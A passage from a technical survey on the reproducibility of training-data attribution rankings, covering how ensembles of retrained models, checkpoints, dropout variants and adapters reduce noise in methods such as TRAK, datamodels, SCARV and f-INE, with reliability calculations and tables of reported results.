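where $p$ is the smaller of the included and excluded fractions, here 0.3. For 2,000 networks, this bounds the typical error at 0.049, and for 4,000 at 0.035. The target also differs slightly from expected leave-one-out influence, because it averages over random subsets of the other training data as well as over seeds.

To check reproducibility, Feldman and Zhang made two separate sets of estimates for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, using 2,000 networks for each set. From each set, they selected same-class pairs of a training image and a test image with an influence of at least 0.15, where the training image also showed clear signs of memorisation. This gave 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, with about 82% in common, a Jaccard similarity of about 0.7. This is strong agreement about the top 0.02% of the 5 million same-class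 pairs in CIFAR-100.

Repeating the retraining can therefore identify the same influential examples, at least when their effects are large. However, Feldman and Zhang chose their threshold partly because agreement was good there, and agreement dropped noticeably at thresholds around 0.1. Far more pairs have a small influence than a large one, so noise pushes many more of them above a lower threshold.

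The effects that reproduce are also few. With 4,000 networks, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a training image's influence on a test image passed their threshold. These pairs involved 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of those had only one influential training image. Influences above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. For a typical test image, no training image passed the threshold, so most of a top-ten list would consist of effects too small to identify reliably even with thousands of retrainings.

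The networks also have to differ in their learned representations. Feldman and Zhang tried to save time by training one full network and then fitting 4,000 new last layers on top of it. Only 38 training images showed clear memorisation, compared with 18,099 for the full networks, and most of the influential pairs had no visible similarity. All 4,000 models shared representations that had already been trained on the whole training set, and averaging over last layers could not remove the effect of that training.

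*Datamodels* (2022) also trains networks on random subsets, but then fits a linear model that predicts a network's output on a query based on which examples were in its subset. The fitted weights are the attribution scores. To test the predictions, the paper trains 100 networks on each of several new subsets and averages their outputs. On CIFAR-10, the predictions match these averages almost perfectly. The test measures only predictions for whole subsets, and two sets of weights could make equally good predictions while disagreeing about individual examples.

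### How many models an ensemble uses

Several models whose attribution scores are averaged into one ranking form an attribution ensemble. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution*, describe tens of independently trained models as typical, note that performance suffers badly with fewer, and look for cheaper replacements based on dropout and adapters. Park and colleagues compared TRAK with the datamodel approach at these sizes:

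| Dataset | TRAK: models | LDS | Datamodels: models | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 (two classes of CIFAR-10) | 5 | 0.20 | 1,000 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.27 | 5,000 | 0.20 |
| QNLI | 10 | 0.42 | 20,000 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 0.19 | 30,000 | 0.14 |

With more computation, datamodels can overtake TRAK. For CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues trained up to 300,000 networks for them.

Mainly for numerical stability, TRAK averages the gradient part of its formula and the $1-p_i$ part separately across models, then multiplies the two averages. If the two parts vary together from run to run, the result differs from the mean of the single-model scores. Training each model on a random subset helps with near-duplicate images, because some subsets contain only one of the pair, and that image gets the credit.

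Park and colleagues also compared TRAK's CIFAR-10 scores with datamodel scores and found a Spearman correlation of 0.19 with 20 models and 0.26 with 100. These figures allow a rough estimate of TRAK's reliability. If noise alone explains the lower correlation with 20 models, the reliability with 100 models must be $(0.26/0.19)^2=1.87$ times that with 20. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the reliability is about 0.03 for one model, 0.4 for 20 and 0.8 for 100. Two ensembles of 20 would share less than a third of their highest-ranked tenth of examples. The estimate is uncertain because TRAK is not a plain average and the comparison covers only examples with a nonzero datamodel weight. Even so, an ensemble that achieves a good LDS may be too small to produce a reproducible list of influential examples.

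This can happen because noise affects the two measures differently. The LDS is proportional to the square root of the reliability, so it levels off early. For an estimator with a single-run reliability of 0.5, going from 9 models to 99 raises the reliability from 0.9 to 0.99 but the LDS by only 5%, which looks like a plateau on a graph. Over the same range, the share of the top tenth that differs between two ensembles falls from 31% to 10%.

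Most work on ensembles reports the LDS rather than list overlap, including the main comparisons by Park and colleagues, Deng and colleagues, and Vary and colleagues. All three groups had already computed the scores needed to compare the lists from two halves of an ensemble, so measuring the overlap would require no further training.

### Forecasting a large ensemble from two models

Vary and colleagues use the fall in noise to predict how well a large ensemble would do without training it. Let $c$ again be the noise-to-signal ratio of one model's predictions, and suppose that the LDS of an ensemble of $K$ models is known. The forecast for $E$ models, in terms of Pearson correlation, is

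$$\rho_E=\rho_K\sqrt{\frac{1+c/K}{1+c/E}}$$

Here $1/(1+c/E)$ is the reliability of the ensemble, and substituting $c=(1-r)/r$ turns it into the Spearman–Brown formula. The forecast removes the loss caused by noise in the small ensemble, then puts back the smaller loss expected in the large one. If an average over two models scores 0.20 and $c$ is 4, an average over ten should score 0.29. The score cannot exceed 0.35, however many models are averaged.

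Vary and colleagues estimate $c$ much as they estimate training noise, but from pairs of attribution models instead of retraining seeds. Subtracting one model's predictions from another's cancels the shared signal, so half the variance of the difference estimates the noise variance of a single model. They then divide this by $K$ and subtract the result from the variance of the averaged predictions to get the signal variance.

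Two models were enough to forecast the LDS of larger ensembles in nearly all tests. The forecasts were within 0.008 of the measured LDS for CIFAR-10 and QNLI, and within 0.005 for WikiText-2. The exception was TRAK on CIFAR-10 with one model per ensemble member, which needed five because its scores vary more.

Very noisy scores need more models because we estimate the signal variance by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the averaged scores. Suppose the signal variance is 1 and the noise variance is 30, about the ratio implied by TRAK's rough reliability of 0.03. The average of two models then has a variance of 16, of which 15 is noise. An error of up to 10% in the noise estimate can move the estimated signal variance from 1 to anywhere between −0.5 and 2.5. With five models, the noise variance of the average is only 6, and it can be estimated from ten pairs of models instead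 of one.

The same $c$ also determines the reliability of the scores used for the ranking, which is $1/(1+c)$. Each prediction is a sum of scores over a random subset, so the correlation between two models' predictions across subsets of equal size is the same as the correlation between their scores across examples. The reliability can therefore be calculated from any LDS study that reports $c$. Converting it into an overlap requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution, so counting the shared examples directly is safer.

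### Combining seeds on redundant text

*SCARV* (2026) directly measures the stability of averaged rankings on text datasets with many duplicates and paraphrases, where small random changes can easily swap the ranks of similar examples. The scores include an example's loss, the model's confidence in the example's label and a version of TracIn. Each score gives one ranking of the whole dataset, not one per query.

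The method, also called SCARV, has four steps:

1. Rescale the scores from each seed to run from 0 to 1, so that no seed dominates because its scores are larger.
2. Mix in a measure of how much each text differs from its ten nearest neighbours, with a weight of 0.2.
3. Pool the scores within each group of near-duplicates and pass the pooled value back to the members, which pulls their scores together.
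4. Take the median of each example's scores over the seeds, normally five.

The researchers compared this with taking the mean or median over seeds. The table shows Spearman correlations between final rankings from separate repetitions, using the loss as the score. The top row is for a simple word-based classifier on film reviews with artificial near-duplicates. The other rows are for DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, fine-tuned on four standard text datasets. The predicted values again come from the Spearman–Brown formula.

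| Data | One seed | Mean of 5, predicted | Mean of 5 | Median of 5 | Full SCARV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, word-based classifier | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| QQP (pairs of questions) | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

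The formula predicts the stability of the mean to within about 0.02, far better than it did for leave-one-out influence. Loss is a simple, well-behaved score, so this supports the idea that the trouble with leave-one-out influence comes from its distribution rather than from averaging. The top of the list also became more stable. For the DistilBERT models, the Jaccard similarity of the top-10 lists rose from 0.45–0.64 with one seed to 0.72–0.81 with the mean of five.

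The plain mean beat the more elaborate method in every row. Full SCARV did better than the best simple alternative in 16 of 18 settings with one seed and 15 of 18 with two, but in none with three or more. Part of its disadvantage probably comes from the median rather than the grouping, because with Gaussian noise the median of five values is only about as precise as the mean of 3.5 values. On naturally occurring duplicates in QQP, grouping raised the correlation slightly, from 0.936 with the median alone to 0.948.

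*SCARV* also warns that stable rankings are not necessarily good ones. Rankings could remain highly stable even when the researchers assigned texts to groups at random, because pooling smooths the scores whether or not the groups make sense. In a search for mislabelled film reviews, full SCARV flagged the most similar sets of examples across repetitions, with an overlap of 0.47 against 0.43 for the median. But the median was more likely to rank a mislabelled review above a correct one, with a probability of 0.72 against 0.69 for full SCARV.

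### What a mean hides

Two examples can have the same expected influence but warrant different decisions. Panda and colleagues describe one suspect example whose removal raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points in every run, and another whose removal raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and otherwise does nothing. The mean gain is 0.1 points for both. Someone who plans to retrain once should remove the first, because removing the second will probably change nothing. Someone who trains ten models and keeps the best may prefer to remove the second, because they have a 65% chance of seeing the larger gain at least once.

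Averaging cannot reproducibly rank two examples with the same true mean when one has a rare, large effect and the other a small, steady one. In 20 runs, the rare effect appears twice on average. It appears at most once in 39% of such experiments, which ranks that example below the other, and three or more times in 32%, which ranks it above. Two laboratories that each average over 20 runs would therefore rank the pair in opposite orders about a quarter of the time. More runs would not make the order reproducible, because the true means are equal. Reporting the spread of each example's scores alongside the mean would distinguish the two.

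Panda and colleagues respond by comparing the full distributions of outcomes with and without the example. They argue that because training consists of many similar small steps, this comparison always approaches a comparison between two bell curves, whose difference can be described by a single number. That number restores a complete ranking, but the argument seems to assume away the problem. An example that has no effect in nine runs out of ten and a large effect in the tenth does not produce two shifted bell curves, so either the limit does not apply to such examples or they do not occur in practice.

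A mean also describes the training procedure, and may not describe the model in use. For representer points on MNIST, the square-root relation gives a correlation of 0.95 between one run's scores and the average over infinitely many runs, so the average is a good guide to any one network. For leave-one-out influence the correlation is 0.49, so even a perfect average would miss most of what made a particular network behave as it did. This matters little to an engineer who intends to retrain, but a person contesting a deployed model's decision needs scores for that model. Averaging over other runs moves the result away from that fixed-seed target, which is the one MAGIC uses.

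## Checkpoints, dropout and adapters as cheaper substitutes for new runs

Training ten networks takes ten times as much compute as training one, so the engineer might prefer to get more out of a single run. If she saved ten checkpoints during training, she can score the images with each and average the results without further training. She could also switch off random units of the finished network or train several small adapters on top of it. These methods produce many rankings with little or no extra training, but the models share much of their training, and averaging cannot remove noise they have in common.

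### Noise that a whole run shares

Two checkpoints of one run have the same starting weights and the same updates up to the earlier checkpoint. If the starting weights happened to steer the network towards recognising antelopes by their horns, it probably still does so a thousand steps later, and images with prominent horns will score too high at both checkpoints. We can therefore split the score of example $i$ at checkpoint $c$ of run $t$ into three parts:

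$$s_i^{(t,c)}=\mu_i+a_i^{(t)}+b_i^{(t,c)}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the expected score, $a_i^{(t)}$ is noise that every checkpoint of the run shares, and $b_i^{(t,c)}$ is noise specific to one checkpoint. Let the two kinds of noise have variances $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$. Averaging over $T$ checkpoints from each of $m$ independent runs leaves a noise variance of

$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_b^2}{mT}$$

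More checkpoints shrink only the second term. Suppose that the shared part makes up 0.6 of the noise variance and the specific part 0.4:

| Runs | Checkpoints per run | Noise variance left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.64 |
| 1 | unlimited | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.10 |

Averaging ten checkpoints of one run reduces noise about as much as averaging 1.6 independent runs, and adding a second run reduces it more than adding any number of checkpoints from the first. If the expected scores also have a variance of 1, the reliability is 0.5 for a single model, 0.61 for ten checkpoints and 0.91 for ten runs. Two rankings made the same way would then share about 32%, 40% and 70% of their top tenth, respectively, by the Gaussian calculation used earlier.

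The formula treats the noise specific to each checkpoint as independent, but neighbouring checkpoints probably share some of it, so averaging them would reduce noise less than the formula predicts. The formula also assumes that the expected score stays the same throughout training. If an example matters early but not late, an average over the whole run estimates something different from the score at the end. TracIn sums over checkpoints to measure influence across the whole run, but someone who only wants to reduce noise in the final score should use checkpoints from late in training.

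### How a ranking moves within a run

Su and colleagues wanted to avoid recalculating gradients when selecting training data, so they measured how much a ranking changes between checkpoints of a fine-tuning run. Their main pool contained 5,000 school maths problems and 5,000 general instructions. They scored each example by multiplying its gradient by the average gradient of a set of target questions, usually maths problems. At a later checkpoint, they calculated the scores twice, once with new gradients for the pool and once with gradients saved at an earlier checkpoint.

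When gradients from step 80 were used for the ranking at step 120, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.952 to 0.991, but the top 10% lost 10 to 22% of its members. Gradients from twice as far back did worse. These are the shares of the top 10% that survived when the target was maths:

| Old gradients from | Ranking at | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| step 40 | step 80 | 63% | 86% |
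| step 80 | step 120 | 78–86% | 89% |
| step 40 | step 120 | 57–60% | 77% |
| step 80 | step 160 | 74% | – |
| step 80 | step 240 | 70% | – |
| step 80 | step 320 | 69% | – |

In the longer run shown in the last three rows, most of the loss had happened by step 160. The next 160 steps added only five percentage points, probably because the learning rate falls steadily and the weights move less. For Qwen, the list also changed more between steps 40 and 80 than between steps 80 and 120, although both intervals are 40 steps.

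The early changes had little effect on the overall correlation. Between steps 40 and 80 of one Qwen run, the Spearman correlation was 0.91, even though more than a third of the top list changed. This may be partly because the examples came from a mixture of sources. All of the top 1,000 were maths problems, so part of the correlation probably comes from separating maths from other instructions, much as the correlations in the two-class image networks came from separating the digits. Among the top 30% of examples by the old scores, the correlation was only 0.64.

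Most of the examples that entered the top 10% had already been close to it. When Su and colleagues recalculated gradients for the top 30% by the old scores, they recovered the new top 10% exactly in all seven comparisons between steps 80 and 120. Between steps 40 and 80, the same procedure recovered about 93% of the new top 10% for Qwen.

The experiment may understate how much rankings change, since both rankings used the later checkpoint's gradient for the target questions. It also doesn't compare training runs. The three seeds in the main experiment determine which examples go into the pool.

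### Rankings with an earlier endpoint

In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida and colleagues ran a different kind of test within a single run. As described earlier, they replaced the final weights of Pythia-1.4B, which their measure uses as its reference, with those from earlier checkpoints. All four reference points are shown here, with the agreement averaged over five intervals of 1,000 texts each:

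| Reference weights from | Spearman correlation with original | Top 5% kept |
|---|---|---|
| step 30,000 | −0.55 | 6% |
| step 70,000 | −0.17 | 32% |
| step 120,000 | 0.57 | 68% |
| step 140,000 | 1.00 | 97% |

The other results fit the explanation given earlier for step 70,000, that rankings reverse once training passes the reference point. With the reference at step 120,000, four of the five intervals come before it and one comes after. Four perfect agreements and one perfect reversal would give an average correlation of 0.6, close to the measured 0.57. With the reference at step 30,000, the same calculation gives −0.6, again close to the measured value.

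The test changes the target of the attribution but keeps the scored checkpoints fixed, so it does not measure how much noise averaging over checkpoints would remove. The 97% means the exact stopping point hardly matters near the end of this run, but a second run would end at different weights.

Nishida and colleagues also compared scores calculated from a nearby checkpoint with scores calculated from the exact weights at each step. In a model with 70 million weights, the Spearman correlation between the approximate and exact scores was 0.59 between steps 1,000 and 2,000, 0.81 between steps 10,000 and 11,000, and 0.95 between steps 100,000 and 101,000. Late checkpoints therefore approximate the steps around them well, but for the same reason they add little new information to an average.

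### Why agreement within a run is weak evidence

Comparing two checkpoints of one run reveals only the checkpoint-specific noise, because the shared part is the same in both. The correlations within a run and between runs are

$$r_{\text{within}}=\frac{\sigma_\mu^2+\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_\mu^2+\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2},\qquad r_{\text{between}}=\frac{\sigma_\mu^2}{\sigma_\mu^2+\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}$$

where $\sigma_\mu^2$ is the variance of the expected scores. Suppose that the expected scores are all equal, so that every ranking is pure noise, and that the noise splits 0.6 to 0.4 as before. Two checkpoints of one run would still correlate at 0.6. If the engineer averaged ten checkpoints and compared the result with the average of ten others from the same run, the correlation would be $0.6/0.64=0.94$. She would have two nearly identical lists, and a new run would agree with them only by chance.

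Subtracting the second correlation from the first gives the fraction of the total variance that comes from shared noise. This requires at least two runs with two checkpoints each, and preferably more, but the engineer could use the result to judge whether saving more checkpoints is worthwhile.

The same problem affects ensemble forecasts. Vary and colleagues use a rule that noise falls in proportion to the number of models, which holds only if the models are independent, and they estimate the noise from differences between models. If the models are checkpoints of one run, the noise they share cancels out of these differences, and the method counts it as signal. With expected scores of variance 1 and the noise split above, the estimated reliability would be 0.8 instead of 0.5. The forecast could still be accurate for adding checkpoints from the same run, but it would underestimate the benefit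 of new runs.

The "checkpoints" in a report may come from a single training run or from separate runs. In their leave-one-out check, Li and colleagues averaged attribution scores over 50 checkpoints, each from a run with its own seed, so the rule applies there.

### An estimate of the shared noise

Figures published by Deng and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the shared part for TRAK. They trained a small network on MNIST digits and measured the LDS of scores averaged over checkpoints of one run and of scores averaged over independently trained models. When noise dominates the scores, the LDS is inversely proportional to the square root of the noise variance, so squaring the ratio of the single-model LDS to the averaged LDS gives the fraction of the noise variance that remains after averaging. Deng and colleagues did not make this calculation.

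| Models averaged | Independent models: LDS | Noise left | Checkpoints of one run: LDS | Noise left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.122 | 1.00 | 0.122 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.217 | 0.32 | 0.170 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.275 | 0.20 | 0.188 | 0.42 |

For independent models, the noise falls to about a third and a fifth, as expected. For checkpoints, both figures fit a shared part of about 0.28 and a specific part of about 0.72. Most of the specific part seems to have nothing to do with training, so this split may not be as favourable as it looks next to the 0.6 and 0.4 in the example.

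TRAK's random projection also adds noise. When Deng and colleagues repeated only the projection on one finished model, the LDS rose to 0.210 with ten projections and 0.217 with 25. The split estimated from the checkpoints predicts almost the same values, 0.21 and 0.22. If each checkpoint had its own projection, as is usual with TRAK, five checkpoints helped about as much as five projections of a single checkpoint would have, so the checkpoints may have removed hardly any training noise.

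This result comes from one small network and one estimator. The independent models were also trained on different random halves of the data, which probably explains some of their advantage.

### Dropout masks on a finished model

Deng and colleagues proposed two cheaper kinds of ensemble in 2024. The first uses dropout, which normally switches off random units only during training:

1. Train a few models independently.
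2. Make $D$ variants of each model by switching off a different random selection of units, at a rate of 10%.
3. Calculate attribution scores with every variant.
4. Combine the scores from all variants of all models.

Dropout variants of a trained model need no further training or storage, but scoring with $D$ of them takes $D$ times as long. A faster version for TRAK computes the gradients once, on the model without dropout, and uses the variants only for the factor $1-p_i$, the probability that the model assigns to wrong labels. This roughly halved the scoring time at a similar linear datamodeling score (LDS).

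In three image-classification settings, five trained models with dropout variants had a higher LDS than 25 independent models without them, a saving of 80% in training time. For a model that generates music, one model with variants did better than ten without. But the random projection again accounts for much of the improvement, as the LDS on MNIST shows:

| | One trained model | Five trained models |
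|---|---|---|
| No repeats | 0.122 | 0.275 |
| 25 projections, no dropout | 0.217 | 0.413 |
| 25 projections with dropout | 0.316 | 0.502 |

New projections alone produced about half of the gain with one model and three fifths with five. Dropout produced the rest, either by reducing noise or by improving the expected scores. The success of the faster version points towards the second explanation. A trained network classifies nearly all its training images correctly and with near certainty, so $1-p_i$ is close to zero for most of them. Switching off some units may reveal differences in how securely the network has learned each image.

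New runs still improved the LDS when dropout was used. With 25 dropout variants per model, going from one trained model to five raised the LDS from 0.316 to 0.502. Five checkpoints from one run, with 25 variants each, reached only 0.373.

### Adapters on a shared base

The second method trains several adapters on the same base model. Deng and colleagues tested it with TRAK on a music model and 5,000 training sequences:

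1. Train a base model on all the data for 10 passes instead of the usual 20.
2. Attach an adapter and train for another 10 passes on a random half of the data.
3. Repeat the second step with other adapters and other random halves, always starting from the same base.
4. Calculate TRAK scores with each adapted model and combine them.

Training requires one shortened base run plus one adapter run per ensemble member. One base model with three adapters matched the LDS of five independent models, with 78% less training time, 61% less scoring time and 80% fewer weights to store.

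Deng and colleagues conclude that effective ensembles do not require fully independent training. Their results support this when ensembles are judged by LDS, but they did not build the same ensemble twice and compare the rankings. As shown earlier, scores with the same LDS can differ greatly in reliability, so an ensemble that matches the LDS of five independent models may still produce a less reproducible ranking.

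All three adapters inherit the base model's starting weights and its first ten passes through the data. This doesn't matter if people will keep fine-tuning the same pretrained language model, because its weights are then a fixed part of the procedure, and adapters with separate seeds and data orders are independent runs. But if the next model is trained from scratch, everything the adapters inherited is noise that all three share.

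No one appears to have published a replication that compares rankings from repeated dropout or adapter ensembles. *dattri* includes the same kind of music model and found that, on its larger models, only TRAK with ensembling achieved a nontrivial LDS. This confirms that ensembling helps in that setting, but it does not show whether dropout or adapter ensembles produce reproducible rankings.

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained five adapters on a frozen GPT-2 to choose training data for larger language models (*Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*). Their method favours examples whose gradients shrink during training and penalises those whose gradient size the adapters disagree on. In 19 of 24 comparisons, models trained on the selected data did at least as well as models trained on random data or on data chosen by a rival method.

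Yuan and colleagues describe the adapters as having different seeds or data orders. But their implementation sums the losses of all five adapters on each batch, so all five see the data in the same order. The disagreement they measure would then come mainly from the adapters' starting weights, and would not reflect variation from the data order or from GPT-2's pretraining. They judged the selection by the quality of the resulting models and did not compare the lists of examples that repeated ensembles selected.

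### f-INE's distribution from one run

f-INE also tries to get information about many runs from one. Panda and colleagues start from a definition that would need hundreds of runs. Train repeatedly, leaving out the example in half the runs, and see how easily the query's loss reveals whether the example was included. f-INE replaces these runs with the two collections of gradient products described earlier, one from batches with the example and one from batches without it, measured after each pass through the data. The auxiliary model, whose products it subtracts from both, has its own random starting weights.

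To compare the two collections, f-INE tries many thresholds. At each one, $\alpha$ is the share of values with the example that lie above the threshold, and $\beta$ is the share of values without it that lie below. The score is whichever of these numbers is largest in magnitude:

$$\mu=\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-\Phi^{-1}(\beta)$$

In theory, if the example has influence $\mu$ on a single step, its influence over a whole run of $k$ such steps is at most $\sqrt{k}$ times as large in magnitude. Panda and colleagues acknowledge that measurements from successive steps are not strictly independent. They use gradient products instead of losses to remove the downward trend in the loss, and subtract the auxiliary model's values to weaken the remaining correlation.

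Even after these steps, the measurements all share the same starting weights, because a run draws them only once. So 100 measurements show how the products vary during training from those weights, but not how they would vary with different starting weights. Anything that shifts both collections equally cancels in the comparison. But the example's own product with the query enters only one of the collections, and it depends on what this particular network has learned. If the starting weights make the example unusually useful to the query throughout training, f-INE cannot separate that effect from a high expected influence.

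The auxiliary model supplies a second set of starting weights, but it requires a second training run. f-INE subtracts the auxiliary model's values and does not use them to estimate how much runs differ, and two runs would give a very poor estimate anyway.

In an example from Panda and colleagues, f-INE gave a high score to a slanted story about Joe Biden because the values without the story had a long tail that the values with it lacked. According to the published algorithm, the batches that produced that tail do not contain the story. Unless the description swaps the two collections, the tail could come from other examples that happened to be in those batches, and the score may reflect those examples rather than the story.

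f-INE's high consistency on MNIST is still relevant evidence, because a score can be reproducible without representing all the variation between runs. But that test reshuffled the data, and Panda and colleagues do not report a test that isolates the starting weights. In the Llama experiment, all three runs began from the same pretrained model. On CIFAR-10, they searched for mislabelled images in three training runs, and the share that f-INE found varied less than for the other methods. Runs can find the same share of mislabelled images while ranking different ones at the top.

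In Karthikeyan and Søgaard's small networks, most estimators' lists changed more with new starting weights than with a new data order. Varying the starting weights is therefore probably the harder test, and f-INE has yet to pass it. The test would require training several networks from different starting weights with the same data order, running f-INE on each, and counting how many examples their top lists share.
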